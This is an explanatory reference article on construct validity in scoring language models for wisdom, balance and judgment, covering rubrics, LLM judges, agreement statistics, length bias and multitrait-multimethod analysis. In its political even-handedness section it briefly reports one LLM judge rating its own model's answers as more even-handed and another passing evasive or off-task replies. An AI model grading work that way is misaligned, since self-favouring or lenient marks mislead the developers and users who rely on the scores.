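# Construct validity in AI evaluations of wisdom, balance and good judgment

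## What it means to score an AI for wisdom, balance or judgment

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the intended quality. Psychologists coined the term in the 1950s for tests of traits such as intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. AI developers face the same problem when they score language models on wisdom, balance and good judgment, which have no answer key. Usually a person or a second model marks each answer against written criteria. The developers defend the result by showing that different raters give similar marks, but whether that is enough is disputed.

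### The care-home case

In an invented case, a woman asks a chatbot whether she should move her father into a care home. He is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice since the autumn, but he wants to stay in his own house. She works full time, lives an hour away and has found a care home with a free room.

An evaluator scores the chatbot's reply from 1 to 5 on three qualities. The first is balance between the father's wishes, his safety and the daughter's limits. The second is foresight about how his health and the family's money may change. The third is admission of uncertainty, since the model lacks some facts, such as why he fell. No fact settles which reply deserves a 5, and two sensible families in the same position might decide differently.

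Markers of a mathematics test do not face this difficulty. If the question is 17 × 24, then 408 is right and every other number is wrong, and a marker needs no opinion about what mathematical ability is. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ProfBench*, a test built on professional tasks such as report writing, observe that tests of language models have often been limited to mathematics, programming and short questions because answers are hard to check. Even with an answer key, people can doubt what a high mark means, because the model may have seen the same sums in its training data, in which case the mark reflects memory more than skill. In the care-home case, people can also doubt whether the marks themselves are right.

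Theories of wisdom differ widely, but brief definitions are enough here. Wisdom is the ability to turn knowledge and good values into sound decisions about how to act. Balance is giving each consideration and each person affected the weight they deserve, which need not be equal. Good judgment is reaching a defensible decision where no rule settles the matter. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) defines wisdom in machines more narrowly, in behavioural terms, as the reliable regulation of decisions as circumstances change. By that definition, the chatbot should revise its advice if a doctor traces the falls to a new medicine, but not if the daughter merely repeats her question more insistently.

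Some developers aim for these qualities. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favors judgment over strict rules, because rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person. It also acknowledges that judgment is less predictable than rule-following and harder to evaluate. Anyone can check in seconds whether a reply recommended professional help, but checking whether it showed good judgment takes a longer procedure.

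### How evaluators make such a score

The evaluator begins by naming the quality and defining it. Bean, Hafner and colleagues report in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that about half of the papers behind AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) leave this step unclear. The quality is called a construct, which means that nobody can observe it directly and people infer it from behaviour. The balance of a reply is a construct, but its length is not, because anyone can count the words.

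Next comes the rubric, the written criteria and score levels by which a rater marks an answer. For balance in the care-home case it might run as follows:

- 1: the reply presents only one side.
- 3: the reply presents the main considerations on each side but leaves some out.
- 5: the reply sets out the considerations on every side fully and fairly.

Some designers break a quality into many small items. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses both exact-answer and rubric scoring, each rubric item covers one aspect of the answer, and a rater can score it without looking at the other items. Piran uses levels from 0 to 4 and ties them to the decision. A reply gets 1 if it acknowledges a consideration without letting it affect the recommendation, and 3 if it builds the core requirements into the recommendation. Length, cautious wording and lists of affected people earn nothing unless they affect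 the decision.

The evaluator then needs many prompts, because one question about one father is too little to judge a model by. Others might be about whether to leave a secure job, report a colleague or lend a brother money. Writing them can be hard work. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models advise people whose circumstances rule out the obvious options, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. The researchers wrote 441 messages by hand and kept 400. The messages never state the writer's constraint outright, so the researchers asked people from the regions concerned to work it out in a sample of 200. They succeeded with 189.

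The models under test answer the prompts, and raters mark the answers. The raters may be people, but people are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a large language model instead, called an LLM judge. The evaluator gives it the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and it returns a mark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: an absolute score for a single answer, a choice between two answers, and a score against a reference answer.

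Iranmanesh and colleagues used absolute scores. Their LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, marked each answer from 1 to 5 on its grasp of the situation, the feasibility of its advice, its tone, its honesty and its safety. The judge had to quote the words that supported each claim, and a quotation that did not match the text voided the evaluation. The researchers compared its marks with those of annotators from the regions and revised the rubric over several rounds until the two agreed well. The final Cohen's kappa was 0.81. Kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what their marking rates would produce by chance; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. This agreement is meaningful to some extent because the annotators knew which advice a person in their region could follow, but it shows only how closely the LLM judge reproduces their marks.

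Averaging turns several thousand marks into a few numbers per model, and the evaluator has to choose what to average. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best of the 15 models that Iranmanesh and colleagues tested, with 4.76 for tone, 4.17 for feasibility and 3.08 for safety. The researchers reported safety separately and left it out of the composite, so the model's overall score was 4.39. Piran would report a model's weakest component instead of the mean. In a hypothetical example, a model whose nine components average 84 out of 100 receives a 75.

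The last step is the report, in which evaluators turn scores into a claim about the model. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution. *Constitutional Adherence*, a web summary, describes how the company ran this evaluation on an earlier model. One model builds test scenarios, and another scores about 1,000 of the resulting conversations from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. A broad ethics dimension covers good judgment, honesty and harm avoidance. Honesty and harm avoidance are also scored separately, but good judgment is not, so a reader who wants to know about it has only the ethics score.

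### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores are when the rater, the item or the occasion changes. If a second rater marks the reply to the daughter, or the same rater marks it again a month later, a reliable procedure gives nearly the same score. Validity is how well evidence supports the meaning people attach to the score. To borrow an example from Bean and colleagues, how fast someone solves a sudoku is a poor measure of intelligence, even if the stopwatch is exact.

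Correlation measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. It ranges from −1, where one set falls in a straight line as the other rises, to +1, where both rise together in a straight line. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relation. Two raters' marks can correlate perfectly without ever matching, as when one rater marks every reply exactly one point below the other.

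Suppose five models answer the daughter, and two raters use the rubric above to mark each reply for balance. The last column records whether the reply weighs the father's wish to stay at home against the danger of another fall or only mentions both. The raters did not have to mark this.

| Words in the reply | Rater A | Rater B | Weighs the wish against the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
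| 200 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 300 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 500 | 5 | 5 | No |

The raters give the same mark to four of the five replies. Their marks correlate at 0.92 and kappa is 0.74, which would satisfy most evaluators. But each rater's marks correlate even more strongly with word count, at 0.97. The two replies that weigh the considerations average 2.75, while the three that only list them average 4.

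Neither rater was careless, but the rubric reserves the top mark for a reply that sets out every side fully, which a longer reply has more room to do. A third rater using the same rubric would probably give similar scores. In planning how to validate a measure of AI wisdom, Piran likewise notes that a second panel applying the same rubric cannot supply evidence that the measure is valid.

The example is simplified, but marks also correlate with length in real data. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared essay marks with word counts. In a set of 24,728 essays by American pupils, the human marks correlated with length at 0.71, and the marks of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.47. In a set by learners of English, the model's marks correlated more strongly with length (0.33) than the human marks did (0.18). The link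 with length is therefore not unique to LLM judges. These correlations don't prove that the human markers or the model rewarded padding, since pupils who write more may also write better.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result with the same ambiguity. Four LLM judges compared summaries of 200 newspaper articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won only 57%. However, the extra words in the uncontrolled summaries may have added content.

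A more direct test is to lengthen an answer without improving it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports such a test on five LLM judges. At least three preferred the lengthened version, while Claude slightly preferred the original. All five could tell a complete answer from a truncated one. Since length misleads some LLM judges, an evaluator has to check whether it misleads the one in use. High agreement with other raters doesn't rule this out if they share the preference.

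### Five views and three questions

People who think about measurement disagree about what the evaluator needs, besides consistent marks, to justify calling the daughter's chatbot balanced. This reference sets out five views.

- Agreement among qualified raters is enough, because balance is the sort of thing competent people recognise, and once they concur there is nothing further for the score to miss.
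- A score must fit a pattern of relations with other measures, rising with other measures of balance and not simply repeating measures of length, politeness or general ability.
- Validity depends on the claim someone makes with the score, so the same marks might justify saying that a reply covers both sides and fail to justify trusting the model with family decisions.
- The quality itself must produce the score, which means that differences in balance have to cause the differences in marks.
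- Wisdom is not one measurable quality, and a single number for balance, foresight and admission of uncertainty may correspond to nothing in the model.

These views differ on three questions, and evidence bears on each. The first is whether raters agree because they see the quality or because they share an error, as the two raters in the table did. If qualified people seldom share such errors, relying on their agreement is reasonable. The second is whether anyone can tell a judgment score apart from a score for style, for other virtues such as honesty, or for general ability. If a balance score always ranked models in the same order as a mathematics test, there would be little reason to think it measured balance. The third is whether the scores predict anything outside the test, such as how a model behaves in other conversations, or how things turn out for the father after his daughter takes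 the model's advice.

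## The view that agreement among qualified raters is enough

Holders of this view argue that, because there is no answer key, the only available test of a score is whether it matches the judgment of informed people. For the care-home case, they would look for people such as geriatric nurses, who have watched many families make this decision.

If qualified raters work separately and still give the same marks, they must be reading the rubric in much the same way, so its wording is clear. Another evaluator can also expect similar scores from new raters, so the result does not depend on which raters the first evaluator chose. One can also argue that people who have never conferred would be unlikely to agree unless something in the reply led them to the same mark.

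Supporters of this view can also point to institutions that rely on agreement to decide more serious matters. In the United States, a jury must be unanimous to convict anyone of a serious crime. Examination boards have a second examiner re-mark samples of essays. Psychiatrists have no blood test for major depression, so they rely on written criteria and on interpreting them the same way. The comparison only partly supports the view, because these institutions can also overturn an agreed verdict. A convicted person can appeal on new evidence, and a psychiatrist sees whether the patient gets better.

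### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers that two raters mark the same way. If they each mark 100 answers as wise or unwise, it is the percentage that both mark wise or both mark unwise.

| | Rater B: wise | Rater B: unwise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: wise | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| Rater A: unwise | 7 | 40 | 47 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 45 + 40 = 85 of the 100 replies, but they would agree on some replies even if they labeled them at random. If rater A called 53% of the replies wise at random and rater B 52%, both would say "wise" for 0.53 × 0.52 = 27.6% of replies and "unwise" for 0.47 × 0.48 = 22.6%, so they would agree on about half the replies by chance.

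Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When raters agree on 85% of cases and would be expected to agree on 50% by chance, their chance-corrected agreement is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. This means their agreement is 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

In its basic form kappa takes two raters and treats every mismatch alike, so a 3 against a 4 counts as badly as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, works with any number of raters, tolerates missing marks and can take the size of a disagreement into account. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement to expect if the marks had nothing to do with the replies:

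alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the care-home table, the two raters differed on one of the five replies, by one point. If the evaluator measures disagreement by squared differences, the average is 0.2 between the two marks of the same reply and 2.33 between any two of the ten marks. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/2.33, or 0.91. Kappa for the same marks was 0.74, so an evaluator who reports agreement has to say which measure they used.

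Evaluators usually translate these figures into words. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) gives the customary scale for kappa: 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. For alpha, the usual advice is to rely on scores of 0.80 or more and draw only tentative conclusions from scores between 0.667 and 0.80.

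These thresholds are conventions. The statisticians who proposed the kappa scale in 1977 called its divisions arbitrary, and no calculation justifies treating 0.61 as safe but 0.59 as unsafe. Researchers also apply the labels loosely. Reese and colleagues describe their own raters' kappa of 0.80 as "substantial" in one place and "almost perfect" in another. Psychiatry has used more lenient thresholds. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites field trials of psychiatric diagnoses in which researchers counted 0.60 to 0.79 as very good. They classed the 0.28 for major depression as questionable, though doctors still diagnose it every day.

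### Even-handedness in political answers

Anthropic relied on agreement when it defended a measure of political even-handedness, a quality close to balance. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A model counts as even-handed if it helps both sides equally well, and it gets a low score if it defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points.

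The LLM judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested. For each pair, it decided whether the first response was better, the second was better, or the two were similarly helpful, and only "similarly helpful" counted as even-handed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Anthropic's own two models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

To check its LLM judge, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had two other models grade the responses to 250 sampled prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of samples, and Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic also makes, agreed on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time, and Anthropic concluded that the models were substantially more consistent than people. It did not describe the human graders, so readers can't tell whether they were qualified in the sense this view requires.

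The percentages look less impressive once corrected for chance. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which accompanies Anthropic's published code, reports a kappa of 0.76 between the two Claude models and 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most pairs pass the test, so two graders who passed nearly everything would usually agree even without reading closely. For Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, 92% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.55 imply chance agreement of about 82%. Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and advises readers to compare the figures with human agreement instead of taking them at face value, but it gives no kappa for the human graders, so readers can compare only the raw percentages.

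The two companies' models also applied "even-handed" differently. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* traces the largest gap, which was over Llama 4, to two kinds of response pair. In one, a response sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying that the issue is complex and people disagree. In the other, both sides got a helpful answer, but one answer was clearly better argued. GPT-5 sometimes passed such pairs, while Claude failed them. Both models used the same rubric but disagreed on whether polite evasion is even-handed, a question close to the core of the concept. Overall agreement of 92% hides such a disagreement if it affects few pairs.

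*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) later found much weaker agreement with nearly the same rubric. It compared three LLM judges, from Cohere, Google and OpenAI, on 2,419 pairs of answers in 16 languages. The kappas were 0.20, 0.28 and 0.61, and the share of pairs judged even-handed ranged from 85.9% with Google's model to 97.2% with OpenAI's. The three judges did agree on which topics came out worst and which side the models favoured. Judges can therefore agree on the pattern of results but disagree on the overall level of even-handedness, which is what a developer reports when it advertises a percentage.

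The researchers then rejected the two LLM judges that agreed best, Cohere's and OpenAI's, and kept Google's, which had agreed least with the others. Cohere's model had reversed the scale for refusals and rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did. OpenAI's had passed long responses that did not do what the user asked. The researchers read 12 of the pairs on which Google's and OpenAI's models differed and decided that the rubric supported Google's in 11. Twelve pairs are a small sample, and the researchers judged them without outside graders. Still, if they had gone by agreement alone, they would have kept a judge that they had good reason to drop.

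Supporters of this view can fairly answer that three language models are not three qualified raters, and that people eventually corrected the problem. That answer also limits what they can conclude from Anthropic's 92%, which measures agreement between models. High agreement between models is not hard to find. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three LLM judges agreed on political leaning with kappas between 0.84 and 0.91, yet they did not place a deliberately balanced response at the centre of the scale.

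OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives no figure for human agreement. It describes a test with about 500 questions, in which an LLM judge looks for five kinds of bias, such as one-sided coverage or political opinions that the model presents as its own. OpenAI checked the judge against reference responses it had written to illustrate its standard of objectivity. On this view, that is weaker evidence than Anthropic's, because it shows only that the judge follows one company's idea of a good answer.

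Even-handedness scores have risen almost to the top of the scale. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, says that Anthropic reported 99% for its Claude 5.5 models in October 2026. The site found neither a count of the prompt pairs nor any mention of who or what had graded them. When nearly every pair passes, comparisons between models depend on the few that fail, and overall agreement between graders is little evidence that they would fail the same pairs.

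### Raters with recognised expertise

Medicine is a better test of the view, because few people doubt that physicians are qualified to mark medical advice. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of replies to health questions, physicians judged whether each reply met written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case was one criterion applied to one reply, and usually two physicians marked it. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

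Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so the disagreement did not come from a few unusually strict doctors. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous as when nothing was uncertain, so evaluators should be able to reduce disagreement a little by writing clearer questions. Genuine medical uncertainty did not affect the odds. But even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, and some of the remaining splits may be legitimate differences of opinion.

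Evaluators commonly treat the level of agreement among physicians as the standard an LLM judge has to reach. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbots, argues that human agreement is the practical ceiling, because nobody can expect an LLM judge to agree with people more than they agree among themselves. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, uses physician agreement as its reference line. Two physicians gave the same mark on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.512. Among LLM judges that did no worse, priority went first to one that the laboratory could run itself, and then to the cheapest.

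Agreement among raters is not a strict ceiling on how well a model can agree with them. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared Google's Gemma-4-31B with the HealthBench physicians using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well one rater's "met" and "not met" marks match another's. The model scored 0.698 against the physicians' marks, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other's. This is possible because a model can come close to the typical physician's opinion while individual physicians vary around it.

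Judges that reach the human level of agreement can still differ in severity, the steady tendency to mark low or high. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, the LLM judge that OpenAI used for HealthBench, so by this measure the two judges are about equally close to physicians. Yet *MeditronFO*'s grades for one model were 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's published ones on one part of HealthBench and higher on two others. The *MeditronFO* researchers decided not to report their scores alongside published ones.

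A standard based on human agreement can also be too easy to meet. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians mark a model's answers to 159 questions and compared each physician's marks with a reference based on the other two. An automated grader was acceptable if it matched the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the margin of error around its own score included their average. A smaller sample widens the margin of error, which makes the second condition easier to meet. Under any rule of this kind, a vague rubric on which physicians often disagree also lowers the standard for the grader.

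Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning for qualities nearer to judgment in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, a study by Google Research and partners that scored people rather than models. Each of 188 young adults did two half-hour group tasks in a chat with AI teammates, which might start a quarrel to test how the participant handled it. Two education specialists from New York University then marked conversations from 1 to 4 for conflict resolution and project management, or recorded that there was too little evidence. The researchers had already refined the rubric wherever experts disagreed or found it ambiguous, and the raters went through several rounds of calibration. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was still between 0.45 and 0.64.

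An LLM judge agreed with the specialists about as well as the specialists agreed with each other, so the researchers used only automated marks in later analyses. But they write that the most compelling evidence would be a match with outside measures of performance, such as reports from managers or teachers, which are largely impractical to collect. Researchers often rely on agreement because it is the evidence they can feasibly gather.

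Reese and colleagues got much higher agreement in a study of chatbot replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists helped them write seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two raters applied these to 64 replies, making 448 judgments each, and reached a kappa of 0.80. They settled on a joint answer where they differed. Three LLM judges then matched the joint answers with kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56.

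Reese and colleagues take this view when they say that agreement between raters validated the criteria. But they acknowledge that neither rater had clinical training. The expertise went into the rubric, and the raters' agreement shows that lay people can apply it. Agreement also varied by criterion. The best LLM judge matched the raters' joint answers perfectly on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, which anyone can check by reading. On whether a reply embellished the delusion, which takes more interpretation, the agreement between a majority vote of the three judges and the joint answers was only 0.34. An average over all seven criteria hides the low agreement on this criterion, which covers one of the most worrying kinds of reply.

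One criterion treats challenging or questioning the user's delusion as a fault, on the grounds that this may push the user to look for further justification. The study also notes that guidelines for clinicians recommend encouraging patients to re-examine their beliefs. The two positions may be compatible, since a therapist can do safely what a chatbot cannot. But even perfect agreement among raters that a reply questions a delusion would not show that questioning it is harmful. For that, the evaluator relies on the five clinicians who wrote the rubric, and the study reports no measure of how far they agreed.

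Situational judgment tests deal with the lack of an answer key by building one from experts' opinions. These tests, which employers have used for decades, describe an awkward situation at work and ask which of several actions is best and which is worst. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave five chatbots one such test in 2024, with 12 situations about teamwork and four possible actions for each. The test's designers had asked 109 team-development consultants, with almost 16 years' experience on average, to rate how effective every action was. The highest-rated action in each situation became the right answer and the lowest-rated became the wrong one.

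Scores could run from −24 to +24. A comparison group of 276 applicants for pilot training averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, and Google's Gemini, the lowest-scoring chatbot, averaged 13.9. When the chatbots rated the actions themselves, their ratings correlated with the experts' at between 0.78 and 0.87. These models are long out of date, but the design is still the most thorough attempt here to base a score on qualified opinion. Mittelstädt and colleagues wrote that a high score shows close agreement with Western experts but does not show that a chatbot would behave well in a real conflict.

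### What agreement does establish

High agreement between independent raters shows that the rubric is clear enough for different people to apply in the same way, that the scores are not one person's whim, and that a similar panel would probably give similar scores. If two qualified raters can't agree on whether a reply is balanced, either rater's score is a weak basis for any claim about the model, and the evaluator knows to check the rubric, the prompts or the raters' training.

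The value of agreement depends on who the raters are. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) checked its LLM judges against three volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory, who rated the political leaning of 100 replies. The correlation was 0.626, but the procedure did not test how well the volunteers could judge political leaning. Of the studies described here, only the durable-skills study, the situational judgment test and those marked by physicians clearly used raters with expertise in what they were marking. Many developers who appeal to rater agreement are therefore relying on the claim that agreement among whoever was available is enough, which is harder to defend than the same claim about qualified raters.

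Critics object that experts can share an error, and ask for evidence from outside the panel. Supporters of the view reply that such evidence also depends on someone's judgment. If an evaluator compares balance scores with a second measure of balance, someone had to decide that the second measure was good. If she visits the father a year later, someone has to judge whether things turned out well. He may be safe and lonely in the care home, or happy at home after a third fall, and no instrument ranks those two outcomes. When Amayuelas and colleagues had to choose between LLM judges, they read the answers.

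Nobody can avoid judgment altogether, but that doesn't make agreement on the marks enough, because one judgment can be evidence against another. The two raters nearly agreed on their marks for the care-home replies. Deciding which of those replies weighed the father's wish against the danger of a fall also took judgment, and the result was evidence against their marks.

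## The view that a score must fit a pattern of relations with other measures

Holders of this view test a score by comparing it with other measurements. Before trusting a balance score, they would list which measures should rise with balance and which should not, then check whether the score fits. They would treat the close link between marks and word count in the care-home table as strong evidence that the marks don't measure balance well, because the idea of balance gives no reason to expect that link.

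### Networks of predictions

The view goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, in which the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered qualities such as anxiety, for which no single outcome can serve as the standard. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe, and they called this set of laws a nomological network. The laws can be loose statistical tendencies, but some must involve observations, or no result could count against the theory.

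One of their examples is an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher who claims only that the test predicts sweating needs no further evidence. But if she claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also mind failing. She then needs results that would be different if the critic were right. The scores in the example also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire, at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness. They have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

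When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the study may be badly designed. The failure alone does not show which. A researcher may revise her theory to fit the result, but she has to test the revision on new data, since anyone can adjust a theory to fit results they have already seen.

Cronbach and Meehl also argue that expert judgment need not remain the standard for a measure. People first judged heat by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly matched what they felt. They came to trust it over their own hands because different observers got the same reading and the readings fitted simple regularities, such as a material always melting at the same temperature. Intelligence tests likewise gained acceptance by agreeing with schoolteachers, and later psychologists would stand by a child's high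 score even if three teachers complained that the child was stupid. Expert marks for balance could also serve as a starting point until a better measure replaces them, but no measure of balance has yet earned more trust than expert judgment.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Trochim points out in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a chapter of an online textbook, that the idea of a network came without a method researchers could use. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treated reliability as agreement between very similar methods of measuring the same trait, and validity as agreement between very different ones. Two LLM judges applying the same rubric to the same replies use nearly the same method, so their agreement shows only reliability.

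A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it does not simply repeat measures of other constructs. The classic failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. These correlations gave little reason to think that social intelligence, as the test measured it, was a separate ability.

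Discriminant validity matters because every score reflects both the quality being measured and the method used to measure it. The method's contribution is called a method effect. A familiar example is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1920 study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. It is hard to believe that intelligence and voice were so closely related in the teachers themselves.

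To detect method effects, an evaluator needs at least two qualities and at least two ways of measuring each. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of all the resulting correlations, and it has four kinds of cell:

- Same quality, same method: the reliability of each score.
- Same quality, different methods: convergent validity, which should be clearly above zero.
- Different qualities, same method: these correlations should be lower than the convergent ones. If they are higher, the method probably affects the scores more than the quality does.
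- Different qualities, different methods: these should also be lower than the convergent ones, and usually the lowest of all.

With three or more qualities, the pattern of relations among them should also stay the same from one method to another.

### A worked matrix for balance and eloquence

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an LLM judge can score balance separately from eloquence. The judge scores several models' replies on both. For a second measure of balance, the evaluator uses paired prompts. Each model gets the care-home question once from the daughter, who leans towards the care home, and once from a brother who wants their father to stay at home. A person notes which considerations each reply relies on, and the model gets a high score if the two lists match. For a second measure of eloquence, readers choose the better-written of two replies without knowing which models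 wrote them.

The evaluator averages each model's scores and correlates the averages across models. The figures are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Balance, LLM judge | Eloquence, LLM judge | Balance, paired prompts | Eloquence, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, LLM judge | (0.80) | | | |
| Eloquence, LLM judge | 0.75 | (0.85) | | |
| Balance, paired prompts | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0.60) | |
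| Eloquence, readers | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | (0.75) |

The judge's balance score correlates at 0.30 with the other measure of balance but at 0.75 with the same judge's eloquence score. If the balance score mainly measured balance, the first correlation should be higher.

The judge's balance score has a correlation of 0.75 with its own eloquence score, but only 0.20 with eloquence as readers see it. The most likely explanation is a method effect, in which a single overall impression of a reply determines both of the judge's scores. If balance and eloquence really did go together, perhaps because a model that writes well also sets out competing considerations well, the second correlation should be high too. Paired prompts may be a poor test of balance, which might explain the 0.30 but not the drop from 0.75 to 0.20, because neither of those figures involves paired prompts. The judge's eloquence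 score agrees fairly well with readers, at 0.50, so the balance score is the more doubtful of the two.

Human raters produce the same pattern. Campbell and Fiske reproduce data on 166 people whose peers rated their intelligence and effort. Ratings of the two traits correlated at 0.66, while objective measures of them correlated at 0.10. In most of the matrices Campbell and Fiske collected, method effects were larger than trait effects. An LLM judge that fails this comparison is therefore no worse than many published psychological measures, though that is a weak defence of its score.

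### Correcting for unreliable measures

Unreliable scores correlate less than the qualities behind them, because random error in either score blurs the relation. The 0.30 could be low partly because the paired-prompt score has a reliability of only 0.60. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if both scores were free of random error:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

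Correcting for unreliability gives a correlation of 0.30 / √(0.80 × 0.60), or about 0.43, between the two measures of balance. Between balance and eloquence under the LLM judge, the corrected correlation is 0.75 / √(0.80 × 0.85), or about 0.91. Low reliability therefore does not explain the pattern. A correlation of 0.91 means that about 83% of the consistent variation in the judge's balance marks (0.91 squared) also appears in its eloquence marks, so reporting both adds very little.

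The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If one judge marks both qualities in a single pass, misreading the reply can distort both marks, and 0.91 may be too high. The correction also doesn't improve the judge's scoring, so any balance score an evaluator publishes still contains the original error.

Contreras (2026) applied the correction to real data in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, which compared the models' descriptions of their own habits with people's ratings of their actual answers. The correction raised the correlation between self-described and human-rated verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71, mainly because the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31. But the 95% interval around the original 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing by a constant does not make the estimate any more certain.

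Modern versions of the matrix include the correction. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, estimate error-free correlations from several indicators of each quality and then formally test whether the convergent ones are higher. They demonstrate this on a school survey with 18,047 records, which is more than the number of language models anyone has to test.

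### Too few models, and too many relatives

Psychologists correlate scores across people. An AI evaluator can correlate them across replies or across models, and the results can differ. Suppose every model writes more eloquently when it takes a side. Within each model's replies, eloquence would then correlate negatively with balance, but the correlation across models could still be positive, because the strongest models might be both more eloquent and more balanced. A developer who advertises its model as more balanced than a competitor's is comparing models, so it needs the correlation across models. Some measures cannot be correlated across individual replies at all, such as a paired-prompt score, which applies only to two replies taken together.

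Researchers can easily collect many replies from each model, but they have few models to compare. Contreras collected 258,097 questionnaire responses, with each model answering every item 30 times, but counted only 25 subjects in the analysis because repeated runs of one model are not independent of each other.

With 25 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.62, so the two measures of balance might be unrelated or might agree quite well. Evaluators would need about 44 models for the interval around 0.30 to exclude zero. With 25 models, the interval around a correlation of 0.75 is narrower, at 0.50 to 0.88, so evaluators can spot a strong method effect more easily than they can confirm modest convergence. Intervals in practice are often wider. In Contreras's data, human and LLM-judge ratings of how responsive the models were correlated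 at 0.59, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.86.

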